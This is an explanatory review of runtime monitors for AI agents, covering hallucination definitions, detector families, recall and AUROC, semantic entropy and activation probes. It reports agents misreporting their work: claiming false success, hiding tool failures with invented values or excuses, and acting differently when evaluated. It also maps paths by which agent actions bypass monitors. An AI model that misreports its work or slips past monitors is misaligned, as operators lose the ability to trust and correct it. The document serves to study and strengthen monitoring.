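# What runtime monitors of AI agents can and cannot catch: hallucination, bias and anomalous actions

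## What runtime monitors see and how they are scored

A runtime monitor is a system that checks what an AI agent writes or does in real use, either during a task or directly after it. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and reading what they return. Companies that deploy agents use monitors to look for invented content (usually called hallucination), biased treatment of people, and anomalous actions, which depart from a baseline of normal behaviour.

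Real-time monitoring of AI agents is a young practice. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, still presented it as something for deployers to adopt, by analogy with the filters that social media companies run on abusive posts. Agents have since moved further from answering questions towards taking actions. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

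In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation. They argue that pre-release testing cannot replace monitoring, because tests run in controlled environments, unlike real use, and the same model can behave differently on the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in real use. The NIST definition also covers server uptime and legal compliance. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* has a narrower focus, closer to the subject here. It describes automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person.

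### One refund and six places to look

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $60 back. The agent calls an order look-up tool, which returns the item, the price, the delivery date and the payment method, a gift card. The agent reasons that the order qualifies for a refund. It calls the payment tool with the order number, the amount and the gift card as destination, receives the reply "accepted", and tells the customer that her refund is on its way. The full record of the task, from the instructions to the final message, is called a run, or trajectory. Runs in research benchmarks are similar. *LifeMem* (2026) reprints a run in which the agent finds a customer by name and postcode, fetches his order, calls a return tool for a kettle and a clock, and reports success.

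| Where a monitor can look | What the refund run leaves there | What a monitor cannot learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The message that the refund is on its way | Whether any payment happened |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's written working on why the order qualifies | Anything that influenced the agent and that it did not write down |
| Tool calls and results | The look-up, the refund request, the amount, the reply "accepted" | Actions taken outside the logged tools |
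| System state | The gift card balance before and after | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computed while producing each word | What happened in the payment system |
| Logs of many runs | Thousands of refunds, with amounts, customers and outcomes | Whether one particular refund was right |

The final text is the easiest of these to collect and often the least informative. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, contains a customer-service conversation in which the model Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or a check in seven consecutive replies but never called a tool. That model made no tool calls in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations (45.5%), while Qwen 3.8 27B made at least one in every one of its own. A monitor that received only the replies would see polite promises and have no tool log to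 show that no tool was called.

Tool records can also reveal that an action is plainly wrong. In a retail task that *LedgerAgent* (2026) uses as an example, a customer returns a $989.70 tablet and asks for the refund on her Mastercard. She had paid by gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on her profile. A simple comparison of the proposed refund with the order record reveals the error.

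However, an agent can do the wrong thing even when every tool call succeeds. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that was told to keep a patient's old appointment until a new one was confirmed. The agent cancelled the old one first and then failed to find a new slot, yet every tool call in such a run can return a success code. In the paper's second example, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and again every step completes normally. The record contains the evidence in both cases (the instruction and the order of the calls in the first, the description of the tour in the second), but only a detector that checks meaning or the required order will find it.

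Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, to produce each word. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) read them as elements such as "making a threat" or "payment processing", then write rules over combinations of those elements. This requires access to the model's internals, which an organization has if it runs an open model on its own machines but generally lacks if it rents a model over the internet.

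A monitor's position matters as much as the kind of record it takes in. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and work out which of them a control can check from each position. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers receives the full content of each request it handles, but it would record nothing if the agent ran a script that contacted a payment service directly. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, would record that connection and nearly everything else the agent's processes do. It would not see the content of the request, however, so it could not distinguish a $60 refund from a $600 one. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every position above the kernel, though their test workload exercised only four paths.

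*The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, reports that current software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the records that monitoring needs. Srikumar and Nguyen add that storing every model call and reasoning step becomes impractically expensive for a process like a bank's client onboarding, and that the data is split among several companies that do not share it. However, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when shown less information.

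### Checks that block, alert or record

A blocking check runs before a step takes effect. The retail rules in the benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) require the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding the payment call until the yes is on record. *LedgerAgent* blocks the forbidden Mastercard refund in this way and returns the reason to the model, which can then correct the request. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) acts even earlier. It reads the reasoning trace one paragraph at a time as the model writes it, and stops generation when it flags a step.

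An alerting check passes the case to a person, who needs the time and knowledge to judge it. A recording check only stores the result for later review. When the detector raises a false alarm, both are less disruptive than blocking, which would delay a customer who was owed money. But both may come too late to stop an irreversible action. Partnership on AI's examples of such actions include financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages.

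Wang and colleagues measured the difference on 32 small tasks, each repeated three times, with a deliberate fault in 72 of the 96 runs. Every update to an order left a permanent audit record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it but could not erase the change from the record. When the system attempted repairs only after a run had failed, the share of runs with a correct final result rose from 25% to 99%, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%. Adding a detector that interrupted the agent mid-run raised the share that avoided unsafe operations to 87.5%. In the runs that still failed, the harmful step had become irreversible before the next check. The detector found all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean ones. This is weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a real shop, because the researchers planted the faults and the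 workflows were small.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

The detector is the part of a monitor that turns input into a score or a flag for one kind of failure. Most detectors belong to one of five families, and many monitors combine them.

- **Fixed rules** compare the record with conditions that someone wrote in advance, such as "no refund above the purchase price"; the rule-based detector in *StepShield* (2026) consists of 847 text patterns drawn from security rule sets.
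- **Trained classifiers** learn from labelled examples to sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable.
- **LLM judges** are language models prompted to decide whether another model's output or run contains a failure, and they make errors of their own.
- **Internal probes** are small classifiers that read a model's activations.
- **Statistical baselines** describe the usual range of past behaviour and flag whatever falls outside it.

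Each family of monitors has its own limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes rules as logical formulas over messages, tool calls and tool results. Such a formula can require that a payee appeared earlier in the run, but the method does not judge the meaning of free text. Llama Guard, a widely used family of trained classifiers from Meta, moderates content. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase a whole disk depends on the surrounding text and does not account for the erasure being irreversible.

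Monitors vary widely in how much computation they add. The rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 millionths of a second per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model calls. One of its rules withholds an answer that contains a number found in no tool result, but it cannot detect a fabricated number if the agent never called a tool, because there is no result to compare. Probes also add little computation, because they use activations the model has already computed. *The cognitive companion* (2026) measured no added overhead from running one, in a small study with approximate labels. Judges need a further model call. A common compromise is to run a light check on everything and send only unclear or suspicious cases to a heavier one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers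 from 23% to about 1% in this way.

### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

In an invented set of 1,000 refund runs, 50 are real failures and 950 are sound. The base rate, the share of all runs that are real failures, is 5%. A detector gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags runs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. The table compares two thresholds applied to the same scores.

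| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Failures let through | 10 | 25 |
| Sound runs flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Sound runs let through | 855 | 931 |
| Recall | 40 of 50 = 80% | 25 of 50 = 50% |
| Miss rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 25 of 50 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 95 of 950 = 10% | 19 of 950 = 2% |
| Precision | 40 of 135 = 30% | 25 of 44 = 57% |

Recall (also called sensitivity, true positive rate or detection rate) is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures. At the lower threshold, a reviewer would open 135 cases to find 40 failures. Precision gets worse as failures become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

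AUROC, the figure research papers quote most often, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound run, with ties counting half. The 50 failures and 950 sound runs make 47,500 pairs; if the failure scores higher in 42,750 of them and none are tied, AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector that answers only yes or no gives no scores to rank, so researchers have to estimate them. *TWGuard* (2026) does this for language-model guardrails by estimating the probability behind each answer and varying the threshold on it.

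Both columns of the table come from the same detector, so they share one AUROC. The shop therefore can't use AUROC to choose between 10 missed failures with 95 false alarms and 25 missed failures with 19 false alarms. The choice depends on how much a wrong refund costs and how many reviewers the shop employs. Researchers call the pair of rates at a fixed threshold the operating point, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes it from AUROC for this reason.

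A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that combined activations with features of the text on a set of high-stakes inputs. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it detected only 64% of the positive cases with a threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results carry planted instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm threshold. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the AUROC ranks single attempts while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten. Two other monitors in that test were set for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao also retrained one detector to perform well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall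 at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms than before. This retraining result was exploratory, since Gao had already inspected the test results.

Moving the threshold helps only if the scores separate failures from sound cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal states for two classes of hallucination. For one class, recall stayed above 83% even at the strictest threshold, with false positives below 4%. For the other, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut recall from 70% to 43% and still left a false positive rate of 23%, because the internal states behind those hallucinations strongly overlapped with those behind correct answers.

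A poor score of that kind can have two different causes. The failure may have left no evidence in the material the monitor receives, in which case a better detector will not help and the monitor needs different input. Or the evidence may be there, but the detector cannot identify it. An evaluation needs to check for both causes, whether the failure is invented content, bias or an anomalous action.

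## What counts as a hallucination and what evidence it leaves

A monitor can confirm a hallucination only by comparing the output with something else, and researchers disagree about what that should be. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

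A hallucination can be a faithfulness error, meaning a claim or action that conflicts with the instructions, sources or tool results the model received, or that has no support in them. It can also be a factuality error, meaning a claim that conflicts with facts about the world. Faithfulness is the older standard. Researchers in summarization counted any passage the source didn't support as a hallucination, even if it was true. The term widened to include false statements in general as models became more capable and people asked them questions without supplying a source.

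Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that anyone who reports hallucinations should specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of it the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In the Holmes example, the conflict policy determines whether the output counts as a hallucination. A runtime monitor also needs its reference during the task or soon afterwards. A benchmark can store the correct answer in advance, but a shop has no stored answer for a new complaint.

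### Confabulations, mistakes and lies

Some false answers are also arbitrary, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked repeatedly for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. The evidence of a confabulation is this disagreement between answers, so a monitor that receives only one answer has to ask the question again. A misconception learned from training data leaves no such evidence, because the model repeats it every time.

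Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation differently. They ask each question in many paraphrases and settings, then call the original error a semantic illusion if any version produces the correct answer and a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong one. The sotorasib error would therefore be a semantic illusion, while a model that gave a different wrong answer each time would be confabulating in both senses. The 2024 definition is more practical for a monitor, which can repeat a question but usually lacks the correct answer that the 2026 test requires.

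Kim and colleagues also argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure" knows to check. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they audited define the term this way. The detection methods they re-evaluated flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, which affects how to interpret detector scores.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to separate from hallucinations when an agent acts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Clicking a button that is not on the page is a hallucination, but opening the wrong page because the agent does not know the software is an ordinary mistake. Liu, Gangal and colleagues similarly separate false beliefs about the environment from bad plans based on correct beliefs. The two definitions give different results for the scheduling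 agent that, against its instructions, cancelled a patient's appointment before confirming a new one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues count actions that violate the task instructions as hallucinations, while Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call this a failure to follow instructions if the agent had the facts right. A monitor has little evidence of whether it did, apart from a reasoning trace that may be incomplete.

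*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) calls a false answer a lie only when the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether the concept is useful for language models. It instead counts misrepresentations as deception if they can influence what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

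The same false sentence can be a lie or a hallucination, so you can't tell which it is from the text alone. Asking the model further questions may help, depending on how they are worded. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured how likely models thought their answers were to be true (belief) and how strongly they would defend them (commitment). When the researchers told the models to give false answers, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, but average commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. Asking a model whether it stands by an answer could therefore be misleadingly reassuring.

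### Five hard cases

The kettle refund can illustrate five cases in which the definitions give different verdicts or the monitor lacks what it needs.

| Case | Factuality error? | Faithfulness error? | Reference that would settle it | Does the monitor have it at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions a two-year guarantee, which exists but appears in no source it received | No | Yes, by the older standard | The agent's sources for support; the maker's terms for truth | The sources, yes; the terms, only if it can look them up |
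| The agent repeats a wrong delivery date from the order record | Yes | No | An independent record, such as the courier's log | Usually not |
| The agent states the correct price without looking it up | No | Yes, if nothing it received gives the price | The conversation and the tool log | Yes, if it receives the full run |
| The agent enters "faulty heating element" as the return reason, and the tool accepts it; the customer said only that the kettle arrived broken | Depends on the kettle | Yes | The conversation and earlier tool results for support; an inspection for truth | The first, if it receives the full run; the second, no |
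| The agent writes "your refund has been processed", but the database has no record of one | Yes | Depends on what the payment tool returned | The payment database | Only with access to the system state |

The guarantee is a hallucination by the older summarization standard, but not under the definition of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, since nothing contradicts it. A monitor that flags every unsupported claim would flag this helpful and true remark, and whether that is a false alarm depends on which definition the shop has adopted. If the monitor checks the delivery date against the same order record the agent used, the two would match even if the record is wrong.

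Lucky guesses occur in tests. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks for which a critical tool was missing, and some agents produced the correct output anyway. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had written the answer without calling any of the required tools. The agents may have memorised the answers, since the tasks came from public datasets. A detector that compares only the final answer with an answer key would pass all of these runs.

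The invented return reason gets through because the tool checks only its format. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider such errors particularly risky because they pass validation and the run continues. A monitor can trace an order number to where it first appeared, but for a free-text reason it has to judge whether "arrived broken" supports "faulty heating element".

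The missing refund is an example of false success, a claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, contrasts it with honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not do the job. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, he classed 616 as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. If the agent never called the payment tool, the log shows that its claim is unsupported. If the tool reported a completed payment that later failed to post, the agent repeated a false result, and only the database would reveal the problem. The benchmark specifies the correct final state for each task, so Advani could also compare the actual final state with it. A shop's monitor has no such specification, so it can check whether a refund exists but not whether the refund was right.

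Deployers can sometimes create the missing evidence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed hid the failure in 10% to 25% of replies, depending on the prompt, by making up a value or giving a false excuse for not providing one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly signalled the failure. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state for the agent to report, reduced the dishonest replies by about a factor of ten and produced a flag that a simple text search can find.

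### Where in a run hallucinations occur

Researchers also classify agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise. The first four kinds below come from *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the last from Qiu and colleagues.

- **Planning:** the agent builds its plan on a false premise, or sets itself subgoals that do not fit the task.
- **Retrieval:** it searches for the wrong thing, retrieves incorrect material or misrepresents the material in a summary.
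- **Reasoning:** it draws a wrong inference or makes an error in a calculation.
- **Tool use:** it leaves out a necessary call, calls an irrelevant tool or supplies wrong arguments.
- **Misreading of tool results:** it makes the right call but omits or distorts what comes back.

In one example of misreading from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent tried to switch from one colleague's chat window to another's, but the switch failed. The screen still showed the first chat, yet the agent acted as if the switch had worked and sent the second colleague's password to the first.

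The categories are not standard. Qiu and colleagues call misread tool results "perception" hallucinations, but *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses that word mainly for faulty sensors and poorly encoded images or sounds. That survey also adds categories for errors in an agent's memory and in messages between agents.

Benchmarks differ even more in how they decide that a run contains a hallucination. *AgentHallu* applies the label whenever the final answer is wrong. Arithmetic slips and errors introduced by the user therefore count, but an invented argument does not if the final answer is still correct. To keep the difficult runs, the researchers also discarded every run on which four LLM judges fully agreed. A detector's score on this benchmark therefore measures how well it predicts wrong answers in disputed runs, which differs from how often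 it would notice invented content in a shop. Human annotators initially agreed on 98.9% of the yes-or-no labels, for which they could consult the correct answer, but on only 81.9% of the hallucination categories and 77.9% of the steps responsible.

Qiu and colleagues built the HaluCheck benchmark by inserting an error of a chosen kind into real agent runs. The label therefore marks a known error regardless of the final answer, although inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses artificial environments, such as chess positions, in which a program can compute whether each claim is true.

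### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

The cases so far concern whether a monitor has a reference for a particular claim. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked more generally what kind of examples a detector would need to learn to recognise hallucinations at all. They proved two theorems about a game with the following rules.

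1. There is a list of possible worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it.
2. An adversary secretly chooses one of them as the real world, K. It also chooses a set of statements, G, which stands for everything a language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K.
3. The detector receives statements from K one at a time. Every true statement appears eventually, and no false one ever does.
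4. At each step the detector may ask whether particular statements belong to G or to particular worlds on the list, but nobody tells it which world is K. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates and gets no feedback.
5. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct, whatever the adversary chose.

The first theorem is that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if some method can identify K from the same stream of true statements. Computer scientists call this identification task language identification in the limit, with each world treated as a "language".

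For one half of the proof, a detector that has identified K can go through all possible statements in turn and look for one that is in G but not in K. The other half assumes that a successful detector exists and uses it to find K. An algorithm strikes out each world that lacks a statement already shown, which eventually removes every world except K and those that contain all of K and more. It then presents each remaining world to the detector as if it were a model's output. The detector will eventually flag the larger worlds as containing hallucinations, because they include statements outside K. K is the first world on the list that the detector keeps judging free of hallucinations.

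Identification is usually impossible. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that it requires every world to have a finite set of statements that do not all belong to any smaller world contained within it. Suppose that only orders 1 to 500 are genuine in world 500, that every other number has a similar world, and that all order numbers are genuine in one further world. A model generates the claim that all order numbers are genuine. After seeing orders 1 to 500, the detector cannot determine whether more will follow. If it clears the model, the adversary can repeat old orders until the detector changes its guess. The detector must eventually do so, because in world 500 no new orders would ever appear. The adversary then shows order 501 and starts again, so the detector never settles.

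Karbasi and colleagues' example is mistaken, though the theorem does not depend on it. In the example, world 1 contains all whole numbers, world 2 the multiples of 2, world 3 the multiples of 3, and so on. They state that no detector can succeed, but the smallest number in each world is that world's number, so a detector can identify K from the smallest number it has seen.

In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, true and false, with a correct label. It only has to check whether the model can output any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear labelled as false, and the detector will be right from then on. This works for every list of worlds. In the example, the label "order 501: not genuine" would be enough.

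Karbasi and colleagues assume clean data, unlimited computing power and unlimited time, and argue that a task impossible under these conditions should be even harder in practice. The same assumptions make the positive theorem less useful, because it guarantees success only after an unknown time and with labels that are never wrong and eventually cover every statement. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels. No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the result without objection, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites it in further work on learning in the limit.

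The negative theorem also does not rule out useful runtime monitors, which work under different conditions. The theorem concerns a verdict on a whole model, where one false statement among billions is decisive, while a monitor judges one run at a time. The model in the game receives no prompt, so the theorem does not cover output that is unfaithful to a source or tool result. The game's detector cannot look up whether a statement is true, but a monitor with access to the payment database can check a refund claim directly. A monitor can also be useful without being perfect. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' method needs no labelled errors and reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on the models they tested in 2024.

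## Detecting false or unsupported text

Detectors of false text differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some compare the text with a source or with further answers from the same model. Others use the model's activations or web searches. Most recent tests used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, partly because researchers cannot read the activations of models they access only through an API. The results may not hold for the much stronger models that companies now deploy.

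### Checking claims against a source

When an agent has received a document, an order record or a tool result, a monitor can test whether this material supports what the agent wrote. This support check has four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false. "Your kettle arrived on 3 March and has a two-year guarantee" contains two.
2. The monitor finds the parts of the source that bear on each claim.
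3. An entailment model compares each claim with those parts. This is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge can do the same job from a prompt.
4. The monitor combines the verdicts, for example by flagging the answer if any claim fails.

Suppose the order record gives 3 March as the delivery date and doesn't mention a guarantee. The verdict is "entailed" for the claim that delivery is on 3 March and "neutral" for the claim about a guarantee. Whether a neutral claim counts as a failure depends on how the shop defines hallucination.

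A support check needs the source and at least one comparison per claim, so longer answers take more computation to check. Entailment models can be fairly small, though. Farquhar and colleagues tested one with 1.5 billion parameters, which compared answers from models with 7 billion to 70 billion. No support check can find an error in the source, such as a wrong delivery date in the order record.

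Support checkers have done badly on difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten models from eight families and had people mark the hallucinations in them. Because readers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, the annotators could also label a passage "questionable" or "benign". Detectors were only about 50% accurate. That result is now dated, and the test was deliberately hard, using articles whose summaries existing detectors had often disagreed on.

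Newer judges do better on the same material. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested several models as judges on FaithBench's 75 articles, using a prompting method called FaithJudge. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported summaries that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.8%, GPT-4o 79.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 84.0%. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models reached 80.7%, barely more than GPT-4o alone. A judge at 84% might miss 16% of the unsupported summaries and wrongly flag 16% of the sound ones. Judges should do better on ordinary summaries, because this set contains only difficult ones.

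Detectors that do not compare a summary with its source seem to be a poor substitute for those that do. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under identical conditions on 17 datasets and four small models. These detectors relied on repeated answers, word probabilities, activations or the model's assessment of its own answer. None reached an AUROC of 0.70 on summaries with any of the models.

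### Asking the same question several times

Often a monitor has no source to check an answer against. It can then ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. This assumes that a model's answers vary more when it makes them up than when it has learned them. Simple measures of variation treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different answers, so Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, measures variation in meaning instead.

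1. **Sample.** The monitor asks the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. **Cluster.** Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. An entailment model or a language model decides this. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If p(C) is the probability of cluster C, the score is

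H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

The standard version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each cluster. If only the model's text is available, p(C) can be the share of samples in the cluster. This discrete version performed about as well.

Suppose a customer asks how long the guarantee on her kettle lasts. Six of the ten sampled answers are two years, three are one year and one is five years. The discrete score is

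H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0. If all ten answers are "two years" and the true figure is one year, the score is still 0 and the error passes with the best possible result.

The score also applies to the question as a whole, not to any one answer, so a score of 0.90 could trigger an alarm even if the agent correctly told the customer "two years". Clustering can cause false alarms too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The method put the year and the full date into separate clusters, so it flagged a correct answer.

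In the 2024 tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wording. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true gave 0.70, and a classifier trained on activations gave 0.69. These averages cover 30 combinations of tasks and models, and all the models were from the Llama 2 generation.

Longer texts require more work. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler adaptation, which samples 25 new responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or do not address a given claim, and computes the entropy over those three groups. However, if all 25 responses contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, so the claim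 looks safe despite strong evidence against it.

Repeated sampling is weakest at detecting errors that the model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drawing 15 extra answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all the extra answers had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

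This collapse is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers selected the errors using much the same agreement test as semantic entropy. More worryingly, across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The method therefore cannot detect a greater share of the errors that remain in larger models.

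One partial remedy is to replace entropy with a score modelled on energy in physics. *Semantic Energy* (2025) does this and reports an average AUROC gain of more than 13% over semantic entropy in cases where semantic entropy indicates confidence. The other partial remedy is to consult a different model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Other pairs of models may share more errors, and errors that a judge shares with the model it checks are a separate problem.

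Each extra answer takes about as much computation as the first. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers consistently needed more computation than those that reuse a single answer, and did not always detect errors better. Asking the model how confident it is needed the least computation but worked poorly. On Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 0.58 over all tasks, compared with 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare repeated answers.

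### Reading the model's activations

A probe avoids the cost of repeated answers by using numbers that the model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training requires both access to the activations and text with labelled errors.

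In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. They had models write long answers on subjects such as biology, biography and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained the probes to predict these labels from activations near the model's final layers.

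In use, the probe scores every token, and a detail receives the highest score among its tokens. Using the maximum makes sense because an error can affect only a small part of a phrase. For example, only the last two digits might be wrong in "born in 2002".

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A stronger version, which also trained small additions to the model's layers called LoRA adapters, reached 0.90. At a 10% false positive rate, recall was 39% for semantic entropy, 65% for the simple probe and 72% for the LoRA version. The adapters can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained with this penalty still had an AUROC of 0.89.

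Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to block answers. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The system stopped the model and returned "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed the threshold, which raised accuracy on the remaining questions. But blocking enough answers to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also blocked about half of the correct ones. They consider this trade-off impractical for real use.

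Probes of this kind target details that do not exist. Many false sentences instead connect real details incorrectly, for example by saying that a real judge heard a real case which that judge never heard. The probes were also not trained specifically to detect text that contradicts a supplied source.

A probe may also learn to detect something other than falsehood, such as the type of text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined RAGTruth, a popular dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied material. In it, 86% of the texts that Llama 2 7B wrote from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every structured-data text and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, while the leading activation-based method scored between 0.73 and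 0.75. On the structured-data texts alone, one version of that method scored 0.40, worse than chance.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different set of questions. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers an explanation. In each dataset, the average activations for false answers differ from those for true ones in a particular direction, but that direction is almost unrelated from one dataset to another (cosine similarity was about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). A probe therefore needs labelled examples from each new domain, although a modest number was enough.

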